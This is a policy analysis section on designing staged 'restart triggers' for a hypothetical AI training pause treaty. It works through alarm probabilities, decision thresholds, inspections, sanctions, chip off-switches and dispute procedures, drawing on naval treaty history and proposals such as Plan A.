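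A partial response can keep some limits in place. Full withdrawal from the INF Treaty ended every limit, including those Russia was still observing, whereas the naval powers kept a common ceiling and the duty to inform each other about new ships. But a ceiling based on poor intelligence can be too low. *Yamato* was 20,000 tons larger than anything the others had agreed to build. The 1936 treaty let each party exceed the common ceiling if consultation failed.

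Who benefits from a deadlock depends on the default rule. A deadlock in the Security Council normally protects the accused, but under snapback it worked against Iran. The escalator clause prevented France from holding back Britain and the United States by refusing to agree. The clause also required less cooperation than snapback, because a navy can build a larger ship by itself, while sanctions need other countries to enforce them.

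## Designing a restart trigger for suspected cheating

Britain, France and the United States raised their battleship limit in 1938 without proof that Japan had exceeded it. Aldova would probably also have to act without proof. It might learn of missing chips, a suspicious building or an informant's story, and the time to respond could run out before anyone confirmed the suspicion. A restart trigger therefore has to define how sure Aldova must be before it resumes training and what it may do while it is still unsure.

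### How much an alarm proves

Suppose Aldova thinks there is a 20% chance that Brenia is training in secret. In any year, Aldova's monitoring has a 50% chance of raising an alarm if Brenia is cheating and a 5% chance if Brenia is honest. In 1,000 situations like this, Brenia would be cheating in 200, with alarms in 100 of those. It would be honest in the other 800, with false alarms in 40. So 100 of the 140 alarms would be real, and one alarm should raise Aldova's estimate of the chance of cheating from 20% to about 71%.

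If Aldova initially puts the chance of cheating at only 5%, the same alarm raises it to about 34%, because false alarms outnumber real ones by almost two to one. The table also shows the effect of years without an alarm and of a second alarm from an independent check with the same error rates.

| Evidence | Starting from 20% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 71% | 34% |
| Two alarms from independent checks | 96% | 84% |
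| Two years without an alarm | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| One alarm after two quiet years | 41% | 13% |

The last row shows a problem with a long pause. Quiet years make Aldova more trusting, so it needs more evidence to become suspicious again, while the growth of computing power leaves it less time to collect that evidence. Quiet years are also little evidence against a project that Brenia started last month. If Brenia could begin at any time, Aldova's suspicion should fall less than it does in the table.

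The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of the pause. If Aldova and Brenia are both honest and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm every year, the chance of at least one during a five-year pause is about 40%. A treaty that let everyone resume training after any alarm could easily end a pause that nobody had broken.

### When the evidence is strong enough

Aldova can make two mistakes. It can restart when Brenia is honest, or wait while Brenia cheats. Let F be the net loss from a needless restart, W the net loss from waiting while a rival cheats, and P the chance that Brenia is cheating. Restarting costs Aldova (1 − P) × F on average, and waiting costs it P × W. Aldova should therefore restart when

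P > F / (F + W)

If a needless restart is three times as costly as waiting while a rival cheats, Aldova should be more than 75% sure.

Gan assumes that every finding is true, so his model has no false alarms, but its payoffs imply a threshold for restarting. If Aldova restarts without cause and Brenia responds by training too, Aldova's payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.0, so F is 1.5. If Brenia is cheating, Aldova gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so W is 0.4. Restarting is therefore better for Aldova only if the probability that Brenia is cheating is above 1.5 / 1.9, or about 79%. One alarm isn't enough to reach that threshold, even if Aldova started with a 20% suspicion, but two independent alarms are enough from either starting point.

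The threshold depends heavily on how dangerous Aldova thinks a race would be. The next table shows how the threshold changes when we vary only the risk of catastrophe if both countries train.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | F | W | How sure Aldova must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 47% |
| 30% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 63% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.4 | 79% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.1 | 95% |

If the risk is above about 53%, Aldova does better to wait even if it has proof that Brenia is cheating. Suppose two allied governments both think there is a 71% chance that Brenia is cheating. The one that puts the risk at 30% would restart after the first alarm, while the one that puts it at 40% would not. Sharing more intelligence about Brenia might not settle their argument, because they disagree about how risky AI is.

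Countries with no prospect of controlling advanced AI have even less reason to support a restart. In Gan's example, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80% if only Brenia trains and 60% if Aldova joins in. A third country would bear the extra 20 percentage points of risk and gain nothing from Aldova's recovery.

A smaller response needs less certainty. Suppose a limited training run would leave Aldova 0.2 worse off if Brenia was honest and 0.3 better off if Brenia was cheating. Aldova could then justify the run at a 40% probability of cheating. This is the main argument for a trigger that works in stages.

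### Four stages

Gan notes that a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify START, a nuclear arms treaty then under negotiation, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. An AI agreement could divide its response in a similar way and set a deadline for each part.

Aldova **asks Brenia for specific information** about a named site or a group of missing chips. Brenia has ten days to answer, and under the treaty silence counts as a refusal. Asking is a small step, so even a weak suspicion can justify it. But asking also warns Brenia, so Aldova should start watching the site beforehand in case trucks leave.

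If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors carry out a **challenge inspection** of the site and report within 20 days. Whether Brenia lets them in is also evidence. Suppose a cheating Brenia would refuse entry 60% of the time, and an honest Brenia would refuse 10% of the time to protect military secrets. A refusal then raises the chance of cheating from 71% to 94%, or from 34% to 76%. Suppose also that inspectors would recognise a real training site 80% of the time. If Brenia lets them in and they find nothing, the 71% falls to about 18%, slightly below Aldova's suspicion before the alarm.

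**A limited matched increase.** If Brenia refuses entry or the inspectors find signs of a breach, Aldova may train with as many chips as Brenia appears to be hiding. If the estimate is 10,000 H100s, Aldova may use 10,000 in a declared data centre, where inspectors can confirm that it isn't using more. The increase ends if Brenia opens the site and accounts for the chips within 30 days.

Gan's model suggests why matching Brenia's compute could be enough to keep Aldova ahead. As Brenia caught up, it would have less to copy, and Aldova's own research would be as fast as Brenia's if Aldova used the same amount of compute equally well. The lead could still become very small, and the method fails if Aldova underestimates the number of hidden chips, as the naval powers underestimated *Yamato*. Drafters should therefore use the upper end of the estimate.

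Full release ends the training limits for both countries. It takes effect if inspectors confirm the breach or if Brenia still refuses access after 30 days. Aldova may then resume training at full speed but doesn't have to.

### Fitting the stages into seven months

In Gan's main example, secret training starts eleven months into the pause and restarting takes two months, which gives a response window of about seven months. The window already allows for the restart time, so Aldova has until about day 210 of Brenia's secret training to decide whether to restart. If the alarm comes on day 120, questioning ends on day 130, the inspection on day 150 and the limited increase on day 180, leaving 30 days in reserve.

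| What happens | Full release | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | Day 180 | Day 210 | 30 days to spare |
| Officials debate the alarm for a month before asking | Day 210 | Day 210 | Just in time |
| The alarm comes after six months instead of four | Day 240 | Day 210 | 30 days late |
| Talks about access add three months | Day 270 | Day 210 | 60 days late |
| Restarting takes four months instead of two | Day 180 | Day 150 | 30 days late |
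| Secret training starts two years into the pause | Day 180 | About day 110 | 70 days late |

The three-month consultation in the 1936 naval treaty would cause the same delay as the talks in the fourth row. To prevent that delay, each missed deadline should automatically start the next stage. Automatic stages wouldn't help two years into the pause, because the alarm on day 120 would be too late. A long agreement would need faster monitoring, or an automatic limited increase before anyone raised an alarm.

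Even the planned timetable weakens deterrence. If the 50% yearly chance of detection is spread evenly over the year, the chance of an alarm within 210 days is about 33%. But the stages take 60 days, so the alarm has to come by day 150, which has only a 25% chance of happening. Under Gan's payoffs, Aldova needs about a 32% chance of responding in time to deter Brenia, so the yearly chance of detection would have to rise to about 60%.

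The limited increase recovers part of this loss because it can begin 30 days after the alarm. If the increase is large enough to keep Aldova ahead, an alarm as late as day 180 is still useful, and the chance of an alarm by then is about 29%.

Requiring two independent alarms before the first stage would reduce mistakes but slow the response. If each check has a 25% chance of raising an alarm by day 150, the chance that both do is only about 6%. It is quicker to use the first alarm to direct an inspection, which can then provide the second piece of evidence.

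### Sanctions and disabled chips

Aldova may be able to hurt or slow Brenia without racing it. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then disrupt the project by other means if those failed. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also considers destroying a violator's infrastructure.

Governments can withdraw sanctions if an accusation proves false, so they can impose them on weaker evidence than a full restart needs. But sanctions don't stop chips that are already running, and export controls can limit new chips but take time to matter. In Gan's full model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to its catch-up time at the start of the pause. Halving the rate at which it copies the leader adds more than twice as much.

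Aldova might therefore gain more time by withholding its research and blocking Brenia's access to its models than by restricting chip sales. It could do both within days, although Brenia might still get the models through other countries. The main escalation risk is that Brenia would retaliate economically. If it cut off minerals or components that Aldova needed for its own chips, Aldova could also become less able to restart training.

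Aldova could also disable Brenia's chips. Manufacturers could make chips that work only while they receive regular authorisation messages, which Aldova could withhold and later restore. This would be less destructive than a military attack. But smuggled or domestically made chips in a hidden data centre might not need the messages, so the shutdown would mainly affect declared chips that serve Brenia's companies and hospitals. Scher and colleagues also think current technology has security flaws that owners could use to bypass remote monitoring, and a remote off switch might have similar flaws.

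An off switch also gives Aldova power over much of Brenia's economy, and Aldova could use that power in an unrelated crisis. Sabotage or bombing could disable chips that lack a switch, but Brenia might treat either as an act of war, and neither could destroy copies of a trained model that Brenia had stored elsewhere.

### Plan A's reversible data centres

Plan A's pause would make a later race much faster if the parties stopped improving AI software but kept building data centres, a problem the plan tries to solve. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about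 two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040.

Gan's square-root rule gives less extreme figures, of about five weeks and four days. Either way, a response process lasting months would be useless.

Plan A therefore makes the new computing power reversible. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them without attacking American territory, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need "continue" messages from the other to keep running. If one country cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's own estimate is a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

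Forethought doubts that the victim could act quickly enough. By the time it noticed the violation, the violator might have copied its new model elsewhere, secretly disabled the off switch or sent troops to defend the data centres. Banning a country's forces from the area around its data centres would reduce the risk of military defence. The arrangement also becomes harder with a third AI power. If Europe placed some data centres within China's reach and others within America's, neither country could shut down all of Europe's computing on its own, and each would have to trust the other to help.

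The victim might also decide not to act. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States could destroy China's in return. Under Plan A, China would have 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States 35%. Each country would also keep chips in storage, out of the other's reach, and China would hold 8% of those and the United States 80%. After both attacks, China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy, or the United States could soon rebuild.

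Such losses make F enormous, so the victim should be nearly certain before acting, but it might have only days to decide. An online critic of the AI Futures Project's plan argued that radar can show that a country has launched nuclear missiles, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI system had crossed a dangerous line. The critic also feared that a country less dependent on AI chips might destroy everyone's data centres to gain an economic advantage.

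Forethought suggests programming reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable and the response faster. It would also remove the last chance for someone to notice a false alarm, and false alarms are likely over a pause of several years.

A simpler alternative is to stop building data centres and factories, then improve AI slowly through better software. Forethought leans towards starting this way because governments could add chips later but would find it hard to destroy valuable ones already built. It acknowledges two drawbacks. Larger models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller models whose reasoning people can't read, and better software is more likely than hardware to leak to hidden projects.

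### Objections to restarting after a breach

A trigger gives governments a reason to make false accusations. In Gan's example, Aldova gets a payoff of 2.5 by keeping the pause and 3.2 by restarting on a false charge while Brenia stays paused. If Brenia restarts too, Aldova gets only 1.0. A false accusation therefore benefits Aldova only if it thinks Brenia is more than 68% likely to stay paused. Releasing both countries from the pause at the same time removes much of the temptation. A treaty with an ordinary withdrawal clause would also let Aldova leave without inventing a violation.

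These replies work less well for inspections. Aldova might accuse Brenia just to look inside a military site, with no intention of restarting. Drafters could require the accuser to open a comparable site of its own, which would make such accusations less attractive. They could also limit the number of challenges each year, although Brenia might then wait to cheat until Aldova had used them all.

A trigger also gives Aldova a reason to stay ready to race. To use the trigger quickly, Aldova needs chips, staff and training plans, which it could also use for a surprise breakout. Inspectors could store the plans and code under seal so that Brenia would know if Aldova removed them, and most of the chips could serve users in the meantime. But computing power would still accumulate, so the problem remains unless the parties also limit the supply of chips.

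The hardest objection to answer is that a restart adds a second dangerous project to the first, which doubles the risk of catastrophe in Gan's example. Supporters can reply that the threat of a restart deters secret training, so Aldova will rarely have to carry it out. That is a good reason to have a trigger, but it doesn't make a restart safe once deterrence has failed.

Even if Aldova would develop AI more carefully than Brenia, as supporters might also argue, finishing first makes the world safer only if it lets Aldova stop Brenia's project or protect people from it. Gan's main simulation assumes that it does. Otherwise, Brenia's project remains dangerous. This risk is a strong reason to put full release last and to choose a response that stops the hidden project, if one is available.

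### Who should decide

A government acting alone can move fastest and doesn't have to reveal its sources. It can also choose a threshold that reflects its own view of the risks. But it would then be judging its own accusation, and it might treat weak evidence as proof because it already wanted to restart.

Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge of their agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members. They want few members so that the council can change the rules quickly. But if one of the two accuses the other of cheating, the accused can block any response that requires both to agree. If agreement isn't required, the council can't restrain the accuser. Other countries could break the tie, but they might favor waiting if they expected to have no control over advanced AI.

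Plan A is less specific about such disputes. In one scene, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while people use it, and American regulators consider this dangerous. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until both agree to a ban. The AI Futures Project's critic objected that governments wouldn't put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle disagreements. The critic also doubted that the United States and China would accept the same procedure, or let other countries outvote them. A co-author replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited proposals for a better one.

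A technical body can establish facts such as how many chips are missing or whether Brenia admitted inspectors on time. It could also estimate the chance of cheating. But it can't determine F and W from technical evidence, because they depend on how much a government values control of AI and how much it fears an accident. It also couldn't always check intelligence that a government refused to share.

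These decisions can be divided by stage. Either government could ask a question or demand an inspection, and the technical body would then certify whether the other had complied. A refusal would automatically allow the limited increase unless both governments agreed to stop it, so Brenia couldn't block the response alone. Each government would decide for itself whether to use a full release. Brenian officials in the technical body might still delay its report, so the treaty should let the limited increase begin if the body misses its deadline. A full release should still require a confirmed breach or a continued refusal.
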